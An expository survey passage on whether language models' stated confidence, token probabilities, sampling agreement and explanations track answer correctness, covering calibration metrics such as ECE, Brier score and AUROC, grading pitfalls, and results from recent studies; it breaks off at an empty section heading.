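# Whether the confidence and explanations that language models report track the quality of their answers

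## What a language model reports about its own answers

People use large language models, which are programs that produce text, to answer questions about homework, medicine, law and code. Along with an answer, a model can give an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right and an explanation. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both, might answer "21" and report 90% confidence. It might then explain that 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21.

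The model's answer, 21, is the correct greatest common divisor, and a reader who can divide can confirm it from the paragraph in a minute. A reader who can't check the steps gets little more from them than an impression of competence. The 90% figure is meaningful only across many answers. It is accurate if about nine in ten of the answers that the model marks 90% are right. The paragraph also doesn't prove that the model used Euclid's method to reach 21. The model might have produced 21 some other way and written the textbook derivation afterwards.

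### How the text comes about, including the "90%"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write out for a question x and an answer y of T tokens:

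p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the question and everything the model has already written.

The model produces the "90%" in the same way as it produced "21". After the word "Confidence:", it computes probabilities for the next token, and "90" is a likely continuation. It does not copy the number from a separate internal measure of confidence. Many things can make "90" likely, including how people usually write about their own certainty and the wording of the request. The same network computes both the answer and the number, so the number may well carry some information about the answer, but experiments are needed to find out how much.

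The confidence a model states can be inconsistent with its decision to answer a question or pass. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) gave five small Qwen2.5 models 500 questions from each of six sets, half of them factual recall and half mathematics. Asked for their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, the models stated 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. The models were also given a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If p is the chance of being right, answering scores better on average than passing only when p − 2(1 − p) is above zero, which means p above two thirds. A model acting on a confidence of 90% should therefore always answer, but the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated 90 or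 higher.

Across all questions, the rank correlation between the number and the choice was −0.07, practically zero. Ghosh and colleagues had set 0.60 in advance as the minimum they would accept. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by 2026 standards. Bigger models may well be more consistent, but a measure should give roughly the same result however one asks for it.

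### Three sources of a confidence value

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking the model for a number, reading the probabilities it assigned to its tokens, or running the question several times and counting how often the same answer comes back.

| Source | How to obtain it | Extra cost | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number, or for words such as "fairly confident" | A few more tokens | Anyone who asks |
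| Token probability | Read the probabilities of the answer's tokens from the model's output | Almost none, as the model computes them anyway | Developers, where the company returns them; anyone running an open model |
| Sampling agreement | Repeat the question and count matching answers | One full run per repetition | Anyone who repeats the question and keeps count |

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for estimating confidence in medical consultations. Ten use token probabilities, thirteen use agreement between answers, and only four ask the model how confident it is, although that is the kind of estimate ordinary users are most likely to see.

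**Stated confidence** requires only a prompt. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) gives the model a text and a possible label for it, asks for the probability from 0 to 100 that the label is correct, and forbids any explanation. It averages the scores from several runs, so the method also relies partly on sampling. Stated confidence also includes verbal hedges, such as opening a reply with "I think", even when nobody asked how confident the model was. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class such hedges, together with refusals to answer, as a separate group of behavioral signals.

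Developers usually receive a **token probability** as a logarithm, or "logprob". A logprob of −0.105 corresponds to 90%. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. For example, an answer of four tokens at 90% each has a probability of only 66%. To correct for length, developers can take the root of the product that matches the number of tokens, here the fourth root, which gives 90% again. OpenAI's *Using logprobs*, a tutorial for developers, suggests using perplexity, which is one divided by that root.

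Both versions still measure the probability of a particular wording, which is a more awkward problem. "21" and "The divisor is 21" are the same answer with different probabilities. Reasoning models add another difficulty because they write out long working before they answer. Once the working has ended in "so it is 21", the token "21" in the final answer is likely to have a probability near 100%, even if the working was unsound.

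Access to these figures has been shrinking. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform. About a year later, a developer, J_Kvt, asked about their absence on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for requests written for OpenAI's software ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the field empty.

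**Sampling agreement** works without any of this access. If a model is asked for the divisor ten times, seven runs might give 21, two might give 7 and one might give 63, so the agreement on 21 is 70%. Longer answers are harder to match. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common solution, in which a second model tests whether two answers imply each other and answers that do are grouped together. The spread over the groups is then measured by the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when all ten runs agree, about 0.80 in the example and 2.30 when all ten differ. The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because the entropy is then also 0.

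The other drawback is that ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and with a reasoning model the customer also pays for hidden reasoning in each run. A sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* shows 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are hidden reasoning. Developers have also lost some control over the randomness that the method depends on. They usually control it with a setting called temperature, which governs how often the model picks something other than the most likely token. OpenAI no longer accepts this setting on GPT-6 models while they reason, and Anthropic's compatibility interface rejects any value below 1 for recent Claude models. An agreement of 70% between runs therefore depends partly on a setting that the user can't change.

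### Kinds of explanation

The paragraph under the answer "21" could be one of several kinds of text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) distinguishes between the reasoning trace, which is the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, a summary of that trace, and a post-hoc explanation, which a model writes after its answer.

A language model computes each token from the text before it, so only text that comes before the answer can influence it. The model computes every word of a post-hoc explanation from a text that already contains "21". Had the answer been "63", the model would have continued from "63", quite possibly with an equally fluent paragraph supporting it.

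Commercial products mostly show summaries of a model's reasoning, or nothing. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide for developers, states that no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty field by default. On several of these models, Anthropic may also refuse requests that try to elicit the internal reasoning in the reply. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only to developers who request one. Google does the same for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, and charges for the full trace although it returns only the summary. Anthropic says its reason is to prevent misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which dates from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, cites safety.

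OpenAI gives a sample summary of a model's reasoning about what the capital of France is. The summary describes the question as straightforward, mentions the option of adding a hint of the city's charm, and ends with a decision to be brief. The final answer is one plain sentence. The summary partly explains the tone of that answer, but not why the answer is Paris.

Raw traces are available from models that anyone can download and run, such as DeepSeek R1, which Palod and colleagues used for that reason, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass the full trace on to developers, and notes that the company's hosted models don't offer this. For most people, then, the explanation on the screen is either a summary by another model or part of the reply itself. A reasoning model has usually finished its working before it writes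 the reply, so any neat steps in the reply are closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a trace, even if they come before the answer.

### Three questions behind "transparency"

Companies and researchers often present all of these reports as making a model more transparent. Dong introduced logprobs by writing, "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." But logprobs show which other tokens the model might have produced at each point, and inferring its reasoning from them takes a good deal of interpretation. The word "transparency" covers at least three questions: whether the report predicts if the answer is correct, whether it describes how the model reached the answer (which researchers call faithfulness), and whether it helps the reader decide what to do or learn something.

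A report can do well on one of three measures and badly on the others: predicting whether the answer is correct, describing how the model reached it, and helping a reader understand it. Sampling agreement may predict correctness, but it doesn't show how the model got 21. The explanation "exercises like this one often have the answer 21" might be perfectly faithful but useless to a student. The derivation by Euclid's method teaches the student how to find a common divisor, even if the model never used that method.

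Readers also have trouble telling which explanations reflect how a model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues showed people with a high-school education DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with 25 participants for each kind of explanation, and asked whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of R1's raw traces and 83.0% of the post-hoc explanations. They found the post-hoc explanations the most helpful even though these had the weakest connection to the process, since they came from another model, DeepSeek V3, which had no part in producing the answers. The study was small and measured opinions.

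A user would like to know how often a given product is right when it states 90% confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for such figures in the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found none, but say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 did include such a measurement.

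## How the match between confidence and correctness is measured

Researchers need a confidence value for each of many answers and a mark of whether each answer is right. They can then measure two properties. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so a well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the actual values. A weather service that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its forecast is the same on rainy days and dry ones.

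### Ten answers from three models

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A states 90% confidence every time, and Model B states 60% every time. Model C states 95% on five questions, all of which it gets right, and 75% on the other five, of which it gets one right.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
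| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.30 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.2325 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy on the most confident half | 60% | 60% | 100% |

To compute the **expected calibration error**, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

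Bin k holds nₖ of the N answers. Of the answers in that bin, aₖ is the share that are right and cₖ is the average confidence. Model A's answers all fall in one bin, where aₖ and cₖ differ by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. Model C's answers fall in two bins of five answers each, with differences of 0.05 and 0.55, which also average 0.30.

So A and C have the same ECE, although only C's confidence is useful. Someone who accepts C's 95% answers and checks the rest will accept no mistakes. Model B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a user judge any single answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two more extreme cases: a model that is always wrong and always states 0% has no calibration error, while a model that is always right and always states 0% has a calibration error of 100%.

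A **reliability diagram** plots the same bins with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, points below it are overconfident and points above it are underconfident. Model A has a single point well below the diagonal, and Model B has a single point on it. Model C has one point slightly above the diagonal, at 95% confidence and 100% accuracy, and one far below it, at 75% confidence and 20% accuracy. The diagram shows that A and C fail in different ways, although both have the same figure of 0.30.

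The **root-mean-square calibration error** uses squared gaps:

RMS error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − cₖ)² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so C scores worse than A. Scale Labs reports the squared version on its leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions. Published figures for "calibration error" can therefore come from either formula, and figures from one aren't comparable with figures from the other.

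The **Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Model A scores 0.01 on each right answer and 0.81 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.33 over all its answers. Lower scores are better, and Model C has the lowest of the three.

**AUROC** measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a random right answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Model C gives the right answer higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in four, so its AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. It would still be 0.92 if C had stated 20% and 10% instead of 95% and 75%.

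Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use, because it does not take into account the confidence values that users see. But that depends on how people use the answers. The ranking that AUROC measures is enough for a person who has time to check half of a model's answers and needs to choose which half, while someone deciding whether to act on an answer with 90% confidence without checking it needs that number to be accurate.

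The person who checks half cares about **accuracy at a given coverage**, where coverage is the share of answers accepted without a check, starting from the most confident. At 50% coverage C's accuracy is 100%, and at full coverage it is 60%. Between these points, C's confidence can't be used to choose which answers to accept, because its last five answers all have the same confidence. Real models also produce many ties. When Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies. A user who wants to accept exactly the best 70% of answers may therefore find no threshold that works.

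### Why the Brier score rewards honesty and ECE doesn't

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster's best expected score comes from reporting its true probability. That the Brier score is one takes only a line to show. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model has no control over the last term. The other term reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p, so stating a confidence above or below p worsens the expected score. When p is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, which is Model B's score, and stating 0.9 gives 0.33, which is Model A's. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts that Glenn Brier, who proposed the score for weather forecasts in 1950, remarked that forecasters could not "game" it. Developers have tried such scoring rules as rewards in training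 because of this property.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can be higher for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities than for one who knows nothing. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50% has an ECE close to zero, apart from sampling error. A forecaster who knows and reports every true probability has an ECE of at least one third. This happens because ECE groups events by forecast, and almost every honest forecast is a different number, so each event forms its own group. The frequency in a group of one is either 0 or 1, which is at least a third away from any of the honest forecasts.

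Wider bins reduce this problem but don't remove the incentive. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing a set of forecasts with their average never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes. Model C's average confidence is 85%. If it had stated 85% every time, its ECE would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.25, but its AUROC would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.5 and its Brier score would have worsened from 0.2325 to 0.3025. A developer who optimized ECE alone would have a reason to make this change.

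The Brier score catches the loss because it contains both properties. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reviews how any proper score splits into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

For the Brier score, miscalibration is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. Discrimination is the average squared difference between the accuracy of each group of answers and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Model A's score is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33. Model C's is 0.1525 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.2325. C has the largest miscalibration of the three models but the best score, because its discrimination more than offsets its miscalibration.

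Resin's case study shows how badly a focus on calibration can mislead. An earlier paper recommended a way of correcting the confidence of image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, but judged it only by a form of ECE. Resin recomputed the results for seven classifiers with the Brier score. On a set of pictures in 100 categories, the correction removed over nine tenths of the miscalibration. But it also worsened the Brier score, raising it to more than two and a half times its original value, and cut accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. The same arithmetic applies to confidence from any source, including language models.

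Hartline and colleagues built a calibration measure that is truthful, meaning that forecasters can't expect a better score by misreporting what they believe. They split the forecasts into those below and those above a boundary between 0 and 1. In each group, they subtract the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecasts and square the result. They add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of forecasts and average over all possible boundaries. The ten-answer example gives 0.09 for Model A, 0 for Model B and about 0.065 for Model C. Model B still comes first, as it must under any measure of calibration alone. A measure can be truthful without being useful, as *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) shows with the example of a measure that gives everyone 0.

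### How the bins change the result

ECE also depends on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries. Ten equal-width bins separate Model C's 75% and 95% answers, but two bins split at 50% put them together, and the ECE drops to 0.25. This happens because C is slightly underconfident in one group and very overconfident in the other, so the two errors partly cancel when the groups are combined. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that ECE underestimates miscalibration in this way for some models and datasets, even with the customary 15 bins.

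Very narrow bins, by contrast, inflate the ECE. Suppose Model B stated ten different confidence levels close to 60%, and each answer got its own bin. The gap would be about 0.4 for every right answer and about 0.6 for every wrong one, giving an ECE of 0.48, although the model is as well calibrated as before. More test questions help, but slowly. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test questions, and the bound on the bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes eight times as many questions.

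*AugMix* (2019) sorts the predictions by confidence and puts 100 in each bin, so that no bin is nearly empty. *V-ECE* (2026) drops the bins and trains a separate program to estimate accuracy from confidence. Equal-width bins are especially awkward for language models because the models mostly report a few round numbers. Dai and Wang note that most of the bins are then empty or nearly so, and that a small change in the number of bins can move a large group of answers from one bin to another. For example, splitting ten bins into twenty separates the answers at 90% from those at 95% but leaves those at 95% and 100% together.

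### What counts as a right answer

Every formula above assumes that the answers have already been marked for correctness. Marking is easy when the answer is a letter in a multiple-choice test or code that can be checked by running tests. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 problems in theoretical computer science, counts a proof as right if a verifier accepts it. But even a clear marking rule needs a correct answer key. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revises faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam and recomputes the calibration errors.

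Short free-text answers are harder to grade. Exact match compares the reply with a reference answer character by character, usually after removing capitals and punctuation, so "twenty-one" is marked wrong if the reference is "21". A looser rule counts shared words. One common version accepts an answer if its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the reference, is above 0.3. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that this rule can reject correct paraphrases, such as acronyms, and that the right threshold may depend on how wordy the model is. The paper instead uses another language model as a "judge" to rate from 0 to 100 how well the answer agrees with the reference.

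The choice of marking method can greatly change how many answers count as correct. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), word overlap marked 25.9% of 790 answers correct, while a small judge model marked 54.6% of the same answers correct. A model that had stated 80% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0.54 under the first method and 0.25 under the second. The AUROC of the confidence measure used in the experiment changed much less, from 0.571 to 0.599.

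AUROC isn't always so stable. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive what happens if each mark is wrong at random with probability e:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2e) + e

If half the answers are right and one in ten is marked incorrectly at random, a true AUROC of 0.92 is measured as 0.84. Such random errors pull every method's AUROC toward 0.5 but leave the ranking of methods intact. Systematic errors can change the ranking. For example, a judge that tends to reject long answers inflates the AUROC of any confidence measure that is low for long answers. Researchers can therefore make their own method look better by choosing a favorable marking rule. When Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately chose the most favorable rule for each method, perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities,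 ranked in the top three in 44.4% of comparisons, up from 12.5% when they averaged over several judges.

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on the uncertainty of generated text. Of these, 61 used a program or model to mark answers, and only 14 of those compared its marks with a person's. Ilia and Aziz then had people mark four small models' answers to 300 factual questions and compared the AUROC of seven confidence measures under human and automatic marking. For one model on a trivia set, stated confidence was the best measure under human marking, with an AUROC of 0.92. That AUROC fell by an average of 0.11 with the automatic judges that agreed best with people and 0.22 with mediocre ones.

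Poor judges could also make a useless measure look good. For the smallest model, one measure had an AUROC of 0.49 under human marks, no better than chance, and poor judges raised it by 0.31. Each comparison rests on only 100 answers, so the individual figures are rough, but in most cases the best measure scored lower under poor judges. Judges that agreed with human marks to a similar degree sometimes ranked the seven measures quite differently, because the effect of a judge's mistakes depends on whether they fall on confident or hesitant answers. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking a judge in the specific comparison it will be used for. They found that a fairly small number of human marks was enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

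Human markers don't fully agree either. Two markers in that study had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous questions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

A long answer may not have a single correct grade. If a model writes a biography with twenty statements and eighteen are true, marking the whole text right or wrong leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. It is also unclear whether "90% confident" would mean that 90% of the statements are true or that there is a 90% chance that all of them are. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the correctness of a long paragraph may be "ill-defined or ambiguous". It mentions comparing confidence with FActScore, the share of a text's individual facts that a source supports. This works for biographies,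 but advice, summaries and essays can also be badly chosen or irrelevant, and there is no agreed label for that. Most published calibration figures therefore come from questions with short answers, although people often ask language models for longer ones.

### The same answers with different confidence

Researchers who compare stated confidence with token probability have reached conflicting conclusions about which is better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much of this conflict could come from the way confidence is measured. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, giving 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 answers each. Each model gave a short guess and stated the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the guess, its stated probability and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the guess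 when they measured its token probability.

A researcher can give an open model any text, append an answer and read off the probability of each token of that answer. Kim and Kang corrected this probability for the answer's length. They measured it in four contexts, ranging from only the question and the word "Answer:", which they call the bare context, to the full prompt that had produced the guess, including the request for a probability.

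| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" (bare context) | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The same, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| Full prompt that produced the guess | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

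With the bare context, stated confidence separates right from wrong answers much better than token probability, but with the original prompt, token probability does better. Changing the context shifted the AUROC difference between the two kinds of confidence by 0.189 on average, which is more than the difference's original size of 0.145. For ECE, the shift was 0.287 and the original difference was 0.304. The 95% interval of the shift excluded zero in 17 of the 20 combinations for AUROC and in 19 for ECE. Under each metric, the better kind of confidence changed in 8 combinations, counting only changes distinguishable from statistical noise.

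The mean ECE of token probability was almost the same in the bare context (0.309) and with the full prompt (0.308), but the direction of the error changed. Token probability was mostly too low in the bare context and too high in all 20 combinations with the full prompt. Which error is larger depends on how many answers the model gets right. The full prompt gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 cases with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the cases with accuracy below 50%.

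Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Asking for a probability hardly affected the ranking, though it raised the token probabilities. The short-guess instruction probably matters because token probability depends on wording. After a bare question, a model would often begin with a full sentence, which makes a one-word "Paris" unlikely even if it is right. When the prompt asks for a short guess, the probability depends more on the choice between Paris and Lyon. The results on multiple-choice questions, where the prompt always asked for a single letter, fit this explanation. There, the shift in ECE was small for four of the five models, and which kind of confidence did better on AUROC never changed.

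Other choices mattered less than the prompt. The default marking rule accepts a guess that contains the reference answer or is contained in it. Replacing this rule with exact match changed the difference in ECE between the two kinds of confidence by 0.181 in the bare context. With the full prompt, the difference changed by only 0.005, because both kinds of confidence were too high and the lower accuracy raised their ECEs by about the same amount. Combining token probabilities in a different way changed the difference by 0.054 to 0.060, and using a different formula for calibration error changed it by at most 0.027. Although the number of bins affects ECE, varying it from 5 to 50 made no difference to how often the better kind of confidence changed.

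The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, of up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker and less consistent in base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. A correction fitted in one context made the Brier score worse when applied in another. This happened in all 20 combinations, by an average of 0.049 to 0.149 depending on the method and direction. Kim and Kang didn't test closed models, long answers or models that reason before they answer, and a program did all the marking. They advise measuring token probability in the prompt where the score will be used, and publishing that prompt in full.

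Stated confidence also depended on wording. Kim and Kang replaced the model's own guess with other answers, without saying where they came from, and had the model state a probability for each. On the trivia questions, the model gave the dataset's main form of a correct answer 11.4 percentage points more confidence than the first alternative form listed, though both were correct. Across all the question sets, it gave the reference answer only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. It gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs and the wrong answer more in 22%. When Kim and Kang repeated the trivia questions with the alternative form as the right answer, the model was slightly more confident on average in the wrong answers than in the right ones.

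## Tests of stated confidence on question sets

On questions with known answers, the calibration error of stated confidence has fallen considerably since 2023, in large part because models now answer more questions correctly. Many models' stated confidence averages around 90% whatever the test, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows as accuracy rises and widens again on harder questions. Discrimination has also improved, but less.

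### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found early evidence that models' confidence can track their accuracy, although they measured token probability rather than stated confidence. They gave multiple-choice questions to Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters and measured the probability of each lettered option. The largest models were well calibrated, but accuracy and calibration both dropped when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. In another test, the researchers showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability of "True". This also gave good results when the prompt included worked examples.

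Most of these models had not been trained on human preferences, the step that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. That training can worsen the calibration of token probabilities, which were unavailable to users of many chat models anyway. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, therefore asked five chat models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to state their confidence as a number. They reported that stated confidence often had half the ECE of the models' own probabilities. But they estimated those probabilities from ten runs per question, so they were comparing stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers.

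Whether the error halved also depended on the prompt. On science exam questions, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.219 when confidence was measured by agreement and 0.201 when the model stated its confidence in a single guess. When the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, the ECE fell to 0.056. All methods did badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.350 there with one guess and 0.198 with four.

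In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested models on harder questions, including arithmetic, law and business ethics, and found heavy overconfidence. Most stated confidence values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.18 and an average AUROC of 0.627, where 0.5 is chance. The older GPT-3 had an average ECE of 0.52 and an average AUROC of 0.513.

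On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% right when it worked step by step, and it stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence couldn't help identify the wrong answers. Measuring agreement across five runs per problem raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on GSM8K, but only from 0.522 to 0.656 on law questions. This is probably because arithmetic slips vary from run to run, while a false belief about the law recurs. That would also help explain why agreement did so poorly on popular misconceptions.

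### Eighty models on one test

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, ran a much broader comparison. They gave 80 models, from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, the questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 12,032 questions on subjects from law to physics. One prompt asked for a short explanation, a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge its wording if it was unsure. Each reply then yielded three measures:

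- the stated number
- the token probability of the whole reply, corrected for length
- a hedging score, for which another model, Llama 4 Maverick, read the reply without its number and rated how certain it sounded

Larger models generally did better. Alibaba's Qwen3 models show this most clearly, because they come in many sizes and can answer either directly or in a reasoning mode, with a long trace first. These are the results for the stated number:

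| Qwen3 model and mode | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, standard | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.911 | 0.526 |
| 4 billion, standard | 0.529 | 0.370 | 0.899 | 0.691 |
| 32 billion, standard | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.925 | 0.689 |
| 235 billion, standard | 0.728 | 0.193 | 0.921 | 0.727 |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 0.766 | 0.165 | 0.931 | 0.783 |
| 32 billion, reasoning | 0.841 | 0.099 | 0.940 | 0.733 |
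| 235 billion, reasoning | 0.880 | 0.025 | 0.905 | 0.778 |

The fourth column, the sum of accuracy and ECE, varies little between models. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so this sum equals its average confidence. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on average confidence. The smallest model answered a quarter of the questions correctly and the largest, in reasoning mode, seven in eight, yet both probably stated about 90% confidence on average. The ECE fell because accuracy rose while stated confidence stayed about the same.

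Tao and colleagues conclude that reasoning mode improves these estimates without needing higher accuracy, but their table doesn't support this for calibration. Reasoning mode cut the ECE of the 32-billion-parameter model by 0.129 while raising its accuracy by 0.144. They also describe the largest Qwen3 model as well calibrated despite a moderate accuracy of 67%, but its accuracy in their full results is 88.0%. The gain in discrimination is better supported, because answering more questions correctly doesn't in itself raise AUROC. Reasoning mode raised AUROC in seven of the eight Qwen3 models they tested with and without it, typically by about 0.05.

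Missing replies make these results harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of replies because their program couldn't find an answer or a confidence in them. Reasoning models often reached the length limit before they finished. If that happened mostly on hard questions, the remaining replies make those models look better than they are.

Across the 80 models, the rank correlation between calibration (ECE) and discrimination (AUROC) was low, and for the hedging score it was close to zero. OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model had the same AUROC for their stated numbers, 0.776, but ECEs of 0.218 and 0.055. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had a low ECE of 0.075 but an AUROC of only 0.578. Someone choosing by ECE would therefore pick Phi-4-reasoning over o1-mini, even though its stated confidence is little help in deciding which answers to check.

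Averaged over all models, the hedging score beat both the stated number and token probability by roughly 10% on each metric. Tao and colleagues see it as a promising way for models to express doubt, but there are reasons to be wary. The advantage is largest for weak models. Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter model, for example, had an AUROC of 0.495 with its stated numbers and 0.760 with its hedging. Small models also often ignored the instructions, and Llama 4 Maverick gave such replies low scores. Tao and colleagues point out that, because many of those replies were wrong, the score separated right from wrong answers even when the small model had expressed no doubt.

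Llama 4 Maverick may also have noticed mistakes in the replies it scored, since it saw the question and the explanation and gets 78.7% of these questions right itself. The check on its scoring can't rule this out, because it used sentences about things the model couldn't know, such as whether somebody will buy a new watch or owns a guitar. Among strong models the advantage mostly disappears. For DeepSeek's reasoning model, the AUROC was 0.776 with numbers and 0.741 with hedging.

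Tao and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3, comparing the base model with the version trained to follow instructions. For all six, the training improved the ECE and AUROC of stated confidence but worsened the ECE of token probability. In the 4-billion-parameter model, for instance, the ECE of token probability rose from 0.324 to 0.418. The text of the paper nevertheless describes an improvement on all three measures.

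Agreement between a model's repeated answers was a better guide to accuracy than its stated confidence. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in standard mode, with ten extra runs per question, agreement had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.228 and 0.689 for stated confidence. Results also varied by subject. The hedging score's AUROC was more than 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology.

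### Reasoning models at similar accuracy

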